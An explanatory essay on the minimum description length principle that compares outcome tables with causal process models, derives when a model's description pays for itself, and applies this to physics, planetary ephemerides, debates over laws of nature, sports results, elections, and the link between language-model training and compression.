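# When a causal model of events compresses better than a table of their outcomes

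## Two ways to record what happened, and how to compare them

A record of events can list every outcome, or it can describe the process that produced the outcomes and list only what that description leaves unexplained. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, a method of inference from statistics and information theory, selects the record that takes fewer bits. This comparison has become relevant to artificial intelligence because language models, the networks behind chatbots, learn by a procedure that amounts to compressing text. According to a popular argument, this training pushes them to represent how the events in the text come about.

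Suppose someone drops a ball 1,000 times from various heights up to 20 metres and times each fall to the millisecond. The longest falls take about two seconds, so each time is one of roughly 2,000 values and takes about 11 bits to record. The full list takes about 11,000 bits. This list is an outcome table, which stores each event's outcome but not how it came about.

The other record starts from the law of fall, t = √(2h/g), where h is the height and g the acceleration due to gravity. The measured times differ slightly from the law's predictions, so the record also includes a correction for each one. If the corrections scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 2 milliseconds, each takes about 3 bits. With 500 bits for the formula, the value of g and the size of the scatter, the whole record takes about 3,500 bits. (The heights appear in both records and cancel out.) These figures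 are invented, but the example is standard. The statistician Peter Grünwald treats a table of heights and fall times the same way in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, describing first the curve, then the heights, then the deviations from the curve.

The law together with its scatter is a process model, a program that gives probabilities for outcomes from the conditions that produced them. The corrections are the residual, the bits still needed to specify the outcomes once the process model is known. With ten drops instead of a thousand, the table is shorter, at 110 bits compared with about 530 for the process model and residual together. The next section calculates how many drops it takes for the table to become the longer of the two.

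### Code length and probability

The code length of something is the number of bits needed to write it down. Short codewords are scarce, since there are only two of length one, four of length two and eight of length three. Large probabilities are scarce as well, because they have to add up to 1: at most two outcomes can have a probability of 1/2 or more, and at most four can have 1/4 or more. Grünwald's tutorial makes this parallel exact. For any set of probabilities there is a code that spends −log₂ p bits on an outcome of probability p, give or take rounding, and any code implies a set of probabilities in turn. An outcome with probability 1/2 costs one bit, one with probability 1/8 costs three, and a one-in-a-thousand event costs about ten. (The result concerns codes in which no codeword is the beginning of another, so that a reader can tell where each one stops.)

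Entropy is the average code length per outcome under the true probabilities P:

H(P) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

No code can beat it on average. In practice nobody knows P, and the code has to use the probabilities Q of some model. The average cost is then the cross-entropy:

H(P, Q) = −Σ P(x) log₂ Q(x)

When data from a distribution P are encoded with a code designed for a distribution Q, the average code length exceeds the entropy of P unless Q equals P. One of Grünwald's examples is a string of 10,000 binary digits with about four 0s for every 1. Its entropy is 0.72 bits per digit, so a code that uses the right proportions needs about 7,200 bits. A model that puts the chance of a 1 at 40% needs 0.85 bits per digit. A bad enough model is worse than none, since one that reverses the proportions needs 1.92 bits per digit, while copying the string out takes only 1.

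Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints the data and then halts, so it needs no probabilities. No general procedure can compute it, and changing the programming language changes it by at most a constant that does not grow with the data. A one-line program can print 2,500 repetitions of 0001. Ten thousand tosses of a fair coin almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list of tosses, because there are far fewer short descriptions than long strings. Grünwald calculates that a code fixed in advance has less than a one-in-a-million chance of saving more than 20 bits on such a list.

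### The two-part code

Since nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity, working versions of MDL search a restricted family of models. The simplest uses a two-part code, a description made of a model M and then the data D as encoded with that model. Its length is the sum

L(M) + L(D|M)

where L(D|M) = −log₂ P(D|M), the residual. The 500 bits for the law of fall are L(M), and the 3,000 bits of corrections are L(D|M).

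Reducing one term tends to increase the other. A polynomial of degree at most n−1 can pass through any n points with different x-values, which brings the errors to zero, but its n coefficients can take as many bits as the points did. A straight line takes few bits to describe but may leave large errors. The sum is usually smallest for a curve between these extremes, one that fits well without following every small fluctuation. For this reason, *Algorithmic information theory* (2008), a survey, presents the sum as a mathematical form of Occam's razor. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) applies the same division to language models, where reusable regularities go into the model and whatever is peculiar to one sample stays in the residual.

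L(M) is the weaker half of the formula because the same model can be long in one language and short in another. Grünwald calls this version "crude" for that reason, and describes later versions that replace the two parts with a single code for a whole family of models. The choice of language hardly matters when the totals are as far apart as 3,500 and 11,000 bits, but it can decide which is shorter when they are nearly equal.

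In MDL, the residual, or noise, is whatever the current model fails to compress, and a better model might still compress it. A large residual can therefore reflect real chance in the events, ignorance of their causes, or both. Grünwald defends the preference for short descriptions as a strategy for learning from limited data. The strategy can work even when the process behind the data is very complicated, so it doesn't assume that the world is simple. A short process model therefore need not be a causal model. In a causal model, the parts represent separate mechanisms, so the model can also be used to predict what would happen if one of them changed.

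### Where the principle comes from

Grünwald's tutorial traces the idea to several origins. Ray Solomonoff, a former student of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, wanted a formal theory of induction, and in 1964 he proposed that the ultimate model of a sequence is the shortest program that prints it. Andrey Kolmogorov (in 1965) and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at the same measure of complexity. Chris Wallace and David Boulton published a closely related method, minimum message length, in 1968, when Wallace did not know of Kolmogorov's notion. Jorma Rissanen introduced MDL in 1978, drawing on Kolmogorov and on Hirotugu Akaike's criterion for choosing between statistical models. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) states the principle that the shortest description of the data provides the best explanation of them.

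Chaitin (2006), in *The Halting Probability Omega*, treats a scientific theory as a program whose output is the data, and holds that the program explains nothing unless it is much smaller than the data. He credits the idea to Leibniz, who in 1686 imagined random ink spots on a sheet of paper. Some equation always passes through the spots, so only a simple one would count as a law. Chaitin's programs reproduce the data in full, but in a two-part code, a law that is slightly wrong everywhere can still shorten the total description, as the law of fall does above.

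### Why a better predictor is a better compressor

Arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s, turns any predictor into a compressor. For example, a forecaster might give "dry" a 90% chance every day and "wet" 10%. To record the weather, the coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and splits it in proportion to the forecast, with 0 to 0.9 for dry and 0.9 to 1 for wet. If day one is dry, the coder keeps 0 to 0.9 and splits that in the same proportions. If day two is also dry, it keeps 0 to 0.81. If day three is wet, it keeps the top tenth of that, from 0.729 to 0.81. The coder then sends enough binary digits to identify a number inside the final interval. The digits 11000 are enough here, because every binary fraction that begins with them lies between 0.75 and 0.782. A receiver with the same forecaster repeats the splits and recovers each day's weather from the part that contains the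 number.

The width of the final interval is the product of the probabilities, 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. −log₂ 0.081 is 3.6 bits, and the coder used five. According to *Test-Time Steering for Lossless Text Compression via Weighted Product of Experts* (2025), the expected code length exceeds the cross-entropy by at most 2 bits in total for a sequence of any length.

On three days with a surprise among them the confident forecaster does worse than a coin, which would have cost three bits. Over 100 days, 90 of them dry, the order changes:

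| Forecaster | Bits for 100 days |
|---|---|
| 50% dry every day | 100 |
| 90% dry every day | 47 |
| Reads a barometer: 98% dry on the dry days, 80% wet on the wet ones | 6 |

The coding method is the same in all three rows, and only the forecasts differ. (The receiver in the last row needs the barometer readings too, just as both records of the falling ball need the heights.)

Language models are trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, by lowering their cross-entropy loss. The loss on each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. If the logarithm is to base 2, this is exactly the number of bits needed to encode the token with the model, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that today's training objective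 is a compression objective. To test this, they paired Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, with an arithmetic coder and compressed a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 8.3% of the original size, compared with 32.3% for the common program gzip. Chinchilla was trained mainly on text, but it also compressed patches of photographs to under half their size and beat PNG, a format made for images.

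Those figures leave out the size of the model. When Delétang and colleagues also counted Chinchilla's parameters, at two bytes each, the compressed Wikipedia file grew to 140 times the size of the original. With a network of 3.2 million parameters, the file grew only from 17.0% to 17.7% of the original size. The adjusted figure is the full two-part code, L(M) + L(D|M), whereas the training loss contains only L(D|M). Whether anything in training penalizes a network for L(M) is a separate question, and part of the answer involves codes that never send the model.

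### Text about events its author only observed

Much of what people write reports outcomes they saw. A sports reporter types a final score without having to work it out, and a chemist copies a yield from an instrument. Someone who has read only as far as "the final score was" and must predict the rest needs either a memory of the result or some grasp of what produced it. In a predictor of text, that memory is the outcome table and that grasp is the process model.

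The AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, builds a general argument on this gap. His target is the belief that a network trained on human writing must top out at the level of the humans who wrote it. He answers that no law limits the intelligence a predictor needs to that of the writer. Among his examples are the results sections of scientific papers, and news stories whose events nobody could have foreseen. Human error is another: a person makes a mistake without effort, while predicting which mistake that person will make takes detailed knowledge of them. He also cites a remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that learning to predict text is learning to predict the causal processes of which the text is a shadow. (Some of his cases, such as a list that prints a product before its two prime factors, are hard because of the computation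 they require, which is a different difficulty.)

So the loss goes on rewarding improvement beyond human ability. In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky about the limit, but argued that the loss function alone does not determine how a model gets there. A model might do its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say, or it might do that thinking by predicting the steps of human reasoning. He proposed asking a model for the outcome of a news story directly, then asking it to continue the step-by-step reasoning of a human trying to foresee that outcome. To the extent that the imitated reasoning does better, part of the model's ability comes from copying human steps. Christiano thought each method would do better in some respects, and he expected AI to transform the world well before the limit, so he considered the question an empirical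 one.

He also doubted that the difficulty of a perfect score means much for a system far from perfect. If you played rock-paper-scissors and saw your opponent's move beforehand, but encrypted, perfect play would require breaking the encryption. A player who wins a third of the games has not broken it, so we learn nothing about that player from the difficulty of perfect play. This argument seems right, and it applies to outcomes in text. We can't conclude that a given network has a model of the process just because having one would lower the loss.

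Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, made a similar point the next day, based on the limited resources that humans and networks have for reducing prediction error. Emulating the process that causes someone's systematic errors may often be the least resource-intensive way to predict them, whereas effort spent predicting their random errors would mostly be wasted. This is close to the two-part code, with computation counted as well. A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that the question no longer mattered in practice by 2024, because developers had added synthetic data and training on human feedback to plain text prediction. That limits what anyone can conclude about finished products, but the question of what predictive training contributes by itself remains open.

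The claim that learning to predict gives a network an understanding of events rests on two premises. The first is that better prediction allows better compression, which follows from how code lengths are calculated. The second is that modelling the process behind the data improves compression; *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), a philosophical account, even calls compression "the representational shadow cast by structure-sensitive prediction". The inference is that networks that learn to predict acquire world models, which are internal structures that track the state and rules of that process.

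## What a table costs, what a model costs, and where they break even

A model of the process behind a set of outcomes shortens the record only when there are enough outcomes for it to save more space than its own description takes up. For the dropped ball, that takes 63 drops. This number comes from a short formula, which also bears on a dispute among philosophers of science, some of whom deny that laws of nature compress real measurements at all.

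### What goes into each record

An outcome table with n outcomes takes n × H₀ bits, where H₀ is the average code length per outcome under the best code that uses how often each value occurs but not the circumstances of each event. The figure of 11 bits per fall time in the ball example slightly overstates H₀, because it treats all 2,000 or so values as equally likely. If the heights are uniform between 0 and 20 metres, long fall times are more common than short ones, and a code that gives the long times shorter codewords needs about 10.7 bits.

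The gap between a plain table and the best code that ignores causes can be much wider. At a desert weather station where it rains on one day in a hundred, recording each day as "wet" or "dry" takes one bit in the table but an average of about 0.08 bits in the code. A causal model of the weather there has to improve on 0.08 bits a day, and comparing it with the table instead would overstate how much it saves.

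The causal model's record begins with the text of a program and its constants, which for the ball are g and the size of the scatter.

Recording g means choosing how many digits to keep. Timing errors partly cancel in an average, so the uncertainty in g after n drops shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Ten drops, timed as before, fix g to within about 0.009 metres per second squared, and 1,000 drops fix it to within about 0.0009. Digits finer than this uncertainty lengthen the model without shortening the corrections. Each extra binary digit halves the uncertainty, which takes four times as many drops. A fitted constant therefore takes about ½ log₂ n bits, plus a fixed amount that depends on its units and plausible range. The growing part is about 5 bits at 1,000 drops and 10 bits at a million. *Introduction to minimum message length inference* (2022) presents estimating constants and choosing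 between models as the same kind of problem, data compression, and choosing how many digits of g to keep is a small example.

The fitted constants add few bits to the model of the ball, but they add many to flexible models. With 1,000 outcomes, a hundred fitted constants take about 500 bits, in addition to the bits for the formula that uses them.

The rest of the record consists of the residual, which averages H₁ bits per outcome (3 bits for the ball), and the inputs, such as the heights. We set the inputs aside for now.

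### The break-even count

The table takes nH₀ bits, and the model with its residual takes L(M) + nH₁. The two are equal when n(H₀ − H₁) = L(M), which gives the break-even count, the number of outcomes at which a process model has repaid the bits spent on describing it:

n* = L(M) / (H₀ − H₁)

The top line is a cost that arises once, and the bottom line is the saving on each outcome. For the ball, 500 / (11 − 3) is 62.5, so the model's record becomes the shorter one at the 63rd drop. (Against the slightly better table at 10.7 bits, it takes 65.)

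A stronger law breaks even sooner. Suppose that each record takes 20 bits in the table, and that a 500-bit model leaves a residual of 4 bits. Then n* is 500/16, or 31.25:

| Records | Outcome table (bits) | Model and residual (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 540 |
| 31 | 620 | 624 |
| 32 | 640 | 628 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 4,500 |
| 100,000 | 2,000,000 | 400,500 |

By the last row the 500 bits hardly matter, and the ratio of the two lengths is close to 4/20. The extra digits of the constants hardly matter either, since for a model with two constants they add only about 12 bits as the number of records grows from 32 to 100,000.

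A large residual delays break-even but doesn't prevent it. If the same model saved only 1 bit of the 20 in each record, it would break even at 500 records, and at 100,000 records it would save 99,500 bits out of 2 million. That saving is only 5%, but it could hardly be luck, by the same reasoning as for the coin tosses in the previous section. The model will eventually break even unless H₁ is as large as H₀. Elections and match results come close to that case, because even a good model may save only a small fraction of a bit per outcome.

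Logarithms are at the opposite extreme. In *Compressibility, laws of nature, initial conditions and complexity*, Chibbaro and Vulpiani (2017) imagine a friend on Mars who needs a table of logarithms. Instead of a long table, we can send a few rules for computing them. The rules stay the same length however many logarithms the friend wants, so H₁ is zero. If the friend wants football results, the message gets longer with every match.

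### Inputs that are missing from the record

The heights cancelled because both records contained them. Suppose instead that the record is supposed to hold only the fall times. The law can't produce a time without a height, so anyone who uses the law now has to add the heights, at c bits per drop. Other inputs appear only once, such as the position of a planet at the start of a long record, and add a fixed amount I. The break-even count becomes

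n* = (L(M) + I) / (H₀ − H₁ − c)

For the ball, predicting each time to within its scatter requires about 8 bits to specify the height, which cancels the 8-bit saving. A better formula wouldn't help, because the height and the correction together encode both the time and the height. On average, that takes at least as many bits as the best code for the time alone.

The inputs can be compressed too if they follow a rule of their own. The physicist Ernst Mach used the refraction of light to argue that laws save us from recording individual cases. Snell's law is that sin α / sin β is constant for a given pair of materials, where α is the angle of the incoming ray and β the angle of the refracted one. Recording an angle to a tenth of a degree takes about 10 bits, so a table needs about 20 bits for each pair. With the law, β needs only a small correction, but α still takes 10 bits if the experimenter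 picked the angles at random. If the experimenter raised α by a fixed step each time, the starting angle and the step replace the whole list of incoming angles. Chibbaro and Vulpiani point out that this second saving depends on how the scientist ran the experiment, while Snell's law accounts only for the saving on β. They don't find the example very deep, but it shows why one should check where the inputs came from before crediting a law with compressing the data.

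Starting conditions are a more favourable kind of input, because one set can serve for a whole history. In mechanics, the state of a system at one moment costs about as much as one or two rows of the table, and the law generates the later rows from it. The price depends on the system. A pendulum needs an angle and a speed. For a turbulent fluid, Chibbaro and Vulpiani estimate the number of variables as Re^(9/4), where Re, the Reynolds number, measures how strongly the flow tends to turbulence. At Re = 1,000,000 that is about 3 × 10¹³ numbers, although the equations of fluid motion fit on one line. (Turbulence is also chaotic, so the starting state needs more digits the longer the record runs.)

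Describing a system's surroundings can take just as much information. Ammonia and arsine, two molecules shaped like pyramids, obey the same quantum equation with different masses. For an isolated molecule, the equation implies that both should be spread over two mirror-image shapes, yet in experiments arsine stays in one. The difference comes from the environment, which contains a very large number of particles. Chibbaro and Vulpiani conclude that it would be unfair to speak of compression here, because so much has to be supplied to the equation. In the formula, L(M) is tiny and I is enormous, so whether the model compresses better than the table depends on how many outcomes share the same I.

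### The planets as a table and as a program

Astronomers publish the positions of the Sun, Moon and planets in tables called ephemerides. DE440, a current example from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), covers the years 1550 to 2650. Park, Folkner and colleagues (2021) describe in *The JPL Planetary and Lunar Ephemerides DE440 and DE441* how they made it by fitting numerically integrated orbits to observations from the ground and from spacecraft. A program starts from trial positions and velocities, calculates the forces, and moves every body forward in small steps. The fit adjusts the starting values and other constants until the computed orbits match the observations as closely as possible.

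The file that JPL distributes for those 1,100 years is 107.5 megabytes, or about 100 kilobytes per year. It's already a compact table, since it stores polynomials that each cover a stretch of days rather than a position for every minute. A separate header file of 22.3 kilobytes holds the constants, which include the planets' masses and their starting positions and velocities. There are hundreds of constants, some fitted and some fixed in advance; DE440's predecessor, DE430, had more than 400. The table is nearly 5,000 times the size of the header.

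The header can't generate the orbits without a program. If the equations of motion and the code that solves them take one megabyte (an invented and probably generous figure), the program and constants together take about as much space as ten years of the DE440 table, which covers 1,100 years.

Park and colleagues also produced DE441, which runs from the year −13,200 to the year 17,191, nearly 28 times as long as DE440. NAIF, the JPL group that distributes navigation data, lists DE440 at 114 megabytes in its own format and DE441 as two files of 1.5 gigabytes each, so the table grew roughly in proportion to the time span. The model hardly changed. Both ephemerides fit the same observations and differ in one assumption about the Moon. DE440 includes damping between the Moon's liquid core and its solid mantle, which makes the calculation diverge when it runs far back in time. DE441 leaves the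 damping out, which makes it somewhat less accurate in the present century.

Users still download the table because looking up a position is much faster than recomputing centuries of orbits. Code length doesn't measure this difference in running time.

This comparison can prove only so much, because the positions in DE440 are the program's own output, not measurements. The program reproduces them with no residual, just as the rules for logarithms reproduce a table of logarithms. Observations do leave a residual, though for the Moon it is small. *The Planetary and Lunar Ephemerides DE430 and DE431* (Folkner, Williams and colleagues, 2014) reports that astronomers know the Moon's present orbit to better than a metre. The distance from Earth to the Moon varies by about 50,000 kilometres, so a table that ignores causes needs about 25 bits to give that distance to the nearest metre, and the computed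 orbit supplies nearly all of them.

### Do laws compress real measurements?

The view that laws of nature compress data goes back at least to Mach, and Solomonoff formalized it in 1964. *Compressibility and the Algorithmic Theory of Laws* (Wheeler, 2019) defends a strong form, on which the laws are the algorithms in the best possible compression of all data about the universe.

McAllister (2003), in *Algorithmic randomness in empirical data*, rejects the whole tradition. He argues that every raw measurement depends partly on perturbations that follow no pattern. In physics these include dirt, friction, vibration, temperature changes and the observer's reactions. He concludes that a data set as a whole is incompressible. On his account, a law picks out a pattern that the data exhibit with a certain amount of noise.

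McAllister's historical evidence consists of laws that scientists found by fitting curves, such as Kepler's first law and Balmer's formula for the lines in the hydrogen spectrum. Balmer's formula gives each wavelength as B n²/(n² − 4), where B is a constant and n a whole number, and it agreed with Balmer's data to one part in 40,000. McAllister grants that this is impressive but denies that the formula compresses the data, because it doesn't reproduce the measured values exactly.

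In a two-part code, the formula doesn't have to match the measurements exactly. Its error is at most one part in 40,000 either way, so it supplies roughly the first 14 bits of each wavelength. If the measurements run to seven decimal digits, or 23 bits, the residual is about 9 bits. It is less clear whether the formula shortened the total for Balmer's own data. He began with four lines, which saves 56 bits, but encoding the constant B takes a good part of that, and the remaining bits may not be enough to encode the rest of the formula. McAllister could therefore be right about Balmer's first data set, but only because it was so small, since each further line saves another 14 bits.

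McAllister also argues that raw data pass statistical tests for randomness. For example, he takes measurements of 999, 1,000 and 1,001 units, which look closely related. If we move the zero point by 1,000 units, they become −1, 0 and 1, and the relation seems to vanish. He concludes that it was an artefact of the scale. Wheeler objects that the choice of zero point is arbitrary, so the test settles nothing. Comparing code lengths does settle the question, because moving the zero point is itself a compression. A number near 1,000 takes 10 bits and a choice among −1, 0 and 1 takes 1.6. Recording the shift takes another 10 bits, but only once, so the shifted data have the shorter code from the second measurement on.

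Another of his tests compares data with a random walk, a series in which each value is the last one plus a random step. Atmospheric temperatures and financial markets pass it. So do the digits of π, as Wheeler points out, although a short program can print them. Even for a true random walk, a list of positions can be compressed by storing the steps instead. If the positions range over 1,000 values and each step is one unit up or down, each position takes 10 bits and each step takes one.

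Scientists can still learn from collecting more data when the data are compressible, contrary to McAllister's next argument. In the lawful case above, each record gives 4 bits of new information to a scientist who already has the law. The formula implies that data would stop being informative only if H₁ were zero.

His most serious argument, in Wheeler's judgement, is that the perturbations differ from one occasion to the next, so no single rule fits every occurrence of a phenomenon. Wheeler answers that a very simple rule might generate the entire universe, perturbations included, just as simple computer programs can draw irregular patterns. Such a rule may exist, but nobody has it, and the two-part code doesn't need it. The perturbations go into the residual, and the total shrinks as long as H₁ stays below H₀.

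Charles Twardy, Steve Gardner and David Dowe made essentially this reply in 2005. As Wheeler recounts it, they relied on minimum message length, a close relative of MDL. It also records a curve and then each point's distance from it, typically as a whole number from −2 to 2. If those five values are equally common, each takes 2.3 bits, far less than a full measurement. They cited dozens if not hundreds of papers that apply the method to subjects such as protein structure, wildfires and the behaviour of lost people, and called each one a counterexample to McAllister. That goes a little too far, because a paper that only ranks models against one another doesn't show that the winner is shorter than the table. But McAllister claims that no empirical data set compresses, so a single paper that includes the table in the comparison and finds the model shorter is enough to refute him.

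According to Wheeler, McAllister answered with two objections in *Algorithmic Compression of Empirical Data* (2005). First, if the data are infinite, the list of distances is infinite too, so the method saves nothing. Second, the list has as many entries as the original data, so he calls the method "enumerative" compression, which he considers fundamentally different from algorithmic compression.

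Wheeler responds to the point about infinity by doubting that the universe contains infinite data. A simpler answer is to compare rates. Chibbaro and Vulpiani define the complexity of an endless sequence as the length of the shortest program for its first N digits, divided by N, in the limit of large N. It is 1 for a sequence with no pattern and 0 for one that follows a simple rule. Records of 20 bits with a 4-bit residual have a complexity of 0.2 or less, however long they go on. As for enumeration, the definition of Kolmogorov complexity that Wheeler uses adds the length of the program to the length of its input. The list of distances is an input, and the definition doesn't limit an input's length.

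McAllister is right that no law produces raw data on its own. His position also looks more plausible as measurements get finer. Suppose the ball's times are recorded to the microsecond instead of the millisecond. The three extra decimal digits are nearly all noise, and they add 10 bits per drop to both the table and the model's record, so H₀ becomes 21 and H₁ becomes 13. The model still saves 8 bits per drop and still breaks even at the 63rd drop. But its record now shrinks towards 62% of the table's length instead of 27%. With enough digits of noise, the percentage saved approaches zero, and the data look incompressible to anyone who judges by percentages, even though the law still saves 8 bits per drop.

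Chibbaro and Vulpiani fall between the two camps. They agree with McAllister that typical data are incompressible, but consider his argument "maybe too sharp". In their account, the law of a system is easy to compress, but the starting condition is not. The description of a chaotic system, unlike that of logarithms, must therefore grow with each step, though it can still be much shorter than the table. In their example, the starting value needs one more binary digit for each further step, whereas a table that gives every value to 20 bits needs 20 more.

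In *Random thoughts about Complexity, Data and Models*, Hosni and Vulpiani (2020) are willing to accept McAllister's summary that a law compresses one component of a data set and leaves the rest as noise, provided that someone can tell the regularity from the noise. That depends on the scale of the description. Describing a fluid molecule by molecule takes a vast amount of information, while describing it by a few quantities such as velocity and temperature takes far less, and those quantities are easier to compress. Weather forecasting is another example. Lewis Fry Richardson's original equations were correct, but they also described fast waves that don't matter for the weather. John von Neumann and Jule Charney saw that forecasters needed equations that left those waves out. Choices like these change H₀ and H₁ before any counting starts.

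A short description can also be hard to find. Chibbaro and Vulpiani consider reconstructing a law from a series of measurements alone, in the favourable case where the system is deterministic. For a fair level of accuracy, the number of measurements must exceed roughly 100 to the power D, where D is the effective number of variables. With six variables, that is about a trillion measurements. A 500-bit law could save more bits than it takes to state after a few dozen records, and still be infeasible to find from the records alone.

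## Elections, match results and other outcomes dominated by chance

A model of events that are mostly chance can need thousands of outcomes to save more bits than its own description takes up, because it saves so few on each one.

The simplest case is a contest with two possible winners. If the first-named side wins half the time, a table that ignores who is playing needs 1 bit per result. Suppose a 500-bit model picks the favourite in each contest, and favourites win 60% of the time. Each result then takes an average of 0.971 bits to encode, so the model saves 0.029 bits per contest and makes up for its own length after about 17,200 contests. If favourites win 90% of the time, the average falls to 0.469 bits and the model makes up for its length after about 940 contests.

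The difference is this large because the saving depends on the square of the favourite's advantage. For a favourite who wins with probability ½ + d, where d is small, the saving is approximately

2.9 d² bits

An advantage of 10 percentage points over even odds saves 0.029 bits per contest. Half that advantage saves a quarter as much, and the model then needs about 69,000 contests to compress the results better than a table does.

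However long the record gets, the model with 60% favourites never shortens it by more than 2.9%.

Using only the overall winning rate can miss part of the possible saving. Favourites who win 60% of contests overall might win 50% of one half of the contests and 70% of the other half. A model that distinguishes the two halves saves 0.059 bits per contest, about twice as much as one that uses only the overall rate, and breaks even after about 8,400 contests.

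### How often the better team wins

*Randomness in Competitions* (2012) estimates how often the lower-ranked team wins in four North American sports leagues. These frequencies convert directly into bits. The table uses the number of games each league played in a full season at the time.

| League | Upsets | Bits saved per game | Games per season | Bits saved per season | Seasons to repay 500 bits |
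|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball (MLB) | 44% | 0.010 | 2,430 | 25 | 20 |
| Ice hockey (NHL) | 41% | 0.023 | 1,230 | 29 | 17 |
| American football (NFL) | 37% | 0.049 | 256 | 13 | 40 |
| Basketball (NBA) | 37% | 0.049 | 1,230 | 61 | 8 |

The NFL and the NBA have the same share of upsets, but the NFL plays far fewer games per season, so its model needs almost five times as many seasons to save as much space as it takes up. These savings are underestimates because the table uses only each league's average share of upsets, which combines lopsided games with evenly matched ones.

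The model also has to specify which teams are better. A full ranking of 30 teams takes 108 bits because there are so many possible orders, and that is more than the model saves on one season's results in any of these leagues. A ranking that stayed accurate for five baseball seasons would save enough bits to make up for its length, but teams change faster than that. One season's results also don't reveal the ranking reliably. By the study's estimate, the best team finishes with the best record in only about three seasons out of ten in baseball, hockey and American football, and in 45% of seasons in basketball.

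### Football matches and the price of a draw

A football (soccer) match can also end in a draw. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, recommends scoring a forecast by the code length it gives the actual result, which forecasters call the ignorance score.

Some other scoring methods give credit for near misses, because a draw is closer to a home win than an away win is. In one disputed example, the first forecast gives 57% to a home win, 33% to a draw and 10% to an away win, while the second gives 60%, 20% and 20%. The home side wins. Supporters of those methods prefer the first forecast because it put more probability on the draw. The second has the better (lower) ignorance score, at 0.74 bits against 0.81.

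Wheatcroft argues that a single match can't show which forecast was better, because that depends on the true probabilities. If the true chance of a home win is 90% and a forecaster says 100%, the forecast looks perfect when the home side wins. But a draw or an away win will eventually happen, and no finite number of bits can encode an outcome that was given zero probability. In his simulations, the ignorance score identified perfect forecasts faster than the two other scores he tested.

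In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) converted the pre-match betting odds for all 104 matches into probabilities, after removing the bookmaker's margin. The market's average logarithmic score was 0.807, which is 1.16 bits per match if the logarithms are natural, as the size of the scores suggests.

On average, the odds gave a draw a 23% chance. If draws are that common and the two teams are otherwise equally likely to win, a code that ignores the teams needs 1.55 bits per match. Knowing the teams saved about 0.38 bits per match, or 40 bits over the tournament. Luck contributed to this saving, since favourites did better than their odds. Teams given about a 62% chance of winning won 78% of the time.

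A saving of forty bits is less than the 48 bits needed to store even one bit about each of the 48 teams. The information about the teams in the market's forecasts came from earlier matches, and including it in a model shortens the total description only over many tournaments, qualifiers and friendlies. At a saving of 0.38 bits per match, it takes about 1,300 matches to offset the length of a 500-bit model, not counting the bits needed for the teams' ratings.

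A national league has more matches but less difference between the teams. In the English Premier League, 20 clubs play 380 matches a season. Over the long run, about 45% of matches are home wins, 25% are draws and 30% are away wins. At those rates, a code that ignores the clubs needs 1.54 bits per match, barely less than the 1.58 bits for three equally likely results, so home advantage by itself compresses very little. If club ratings reduced the 1.54 bits to 1.40, they would save 0.14 bits per match, or about 53 bits per season.

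At 5 bits each, the 20 ratings take 100 bits, and it takes just under two seasons of results to save that many. By then, several clubs have been relegated and the others have bought and sold players. If the ratings have to be replaced every season, they take more bits than they save. A coarser scale that sorts the clubs into strong, average and weak takes only 32 bits, so it is worthwhile if the three groups preserve more than 60% of the saving.

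It is better to send a rule for computing the ratings than the ratings themselves. Elo ratings, first used in chess, go up after a win and down after a loss, by an amount that depends on the opponent's rating. A receiver who has decoded the earlier results can use the rule to compute the current ratings. If the rule takes 500 bits, the predictions will have saved that many bits by the tenth season.

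### Close elections, their margins and their states

In November 2024, forecasts of the US presidential election were so close that recording the winner would still take about one bit. Nate Silver gave each candidate a 50% chance, and Real Clear Politics, which averages polls, had the vote tied at 48.5% each. *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025) compares a 50-50 forecast with a bookmaker's even line on a game between well-matched teams. An even line can be the best estimate available, and a forecaster who moved away from it without new information would need more bits on average to record the result.

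A forecast can save bits on a candidate's vote share even if it doesn't help predict the winner. Suppose the candidate's share of the two-party vote could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Recording it to a tenth of a point takes 7.6 bits. If a forecast misses by 1 point on average, with errors that follow a bell curve, recording the error takes about 5.7 bits. The forecast therefore saves about 2 bits, even if it's centred on exactly 50% and so gives both candidates the same chance of winning.

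The number of bits needed to encode the winner also depends on the date of the forecast. In late August 2024, Kamala Harris had about 51.5% of the two-party vote in the polls. *What's gonna happen between now and November 5* (2024) reports that the polls moved by about 3 points over the last 70 days of the 1988 campaign, and by about 9 points in 1976. If the final share scatters around 51.5% with a standard deviation of 3 points, the leader wins the popular vote 69% of the time, and encoding the winner takes 0.89 bits on average. If the standard deviation is 1 point, as it might be on the eve of the election, a candidate with the same lead wins 93% of the time, and encoding the winner takes 0.35 bits on average.

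One national election also produces fifty state results, which share causes such as a recession or an unpopular candidate that move many states in the same direction. Suppose each state's vote changes by a national swing, with a standard deviation of 3 points, plus a local change, with a standard deviation of 1 point. Recording the fifty changes separately, to a tenth of a point, takes about 350 bits. Recording the swing once takes 7 bits, and the local changes take another 268. Recording the swing separately therefore saves about 76 bits in one election, and it would shorten the record with as few as five states.

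The winners of the states compress in a similar way. Suppose that 40 states are safe and 10 are competitive, and that a forecaster knows the order of the 10 from most to least favourable to one party. If the swing were perfectly uniform, that party would win every state down to some point in the order and lose the rest. That point could fall in only 11 places, so recording the ten winners would take at most 3.5 bits instead of 10. Local changes add some bits back. A state with an expected share of 52% after the national swing takes about 0.16 bits. One at 50% still takes a full bit, so a model can compress the national map substantially without helping to predict the closest state.

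### How many elections it takes to compare forecasters

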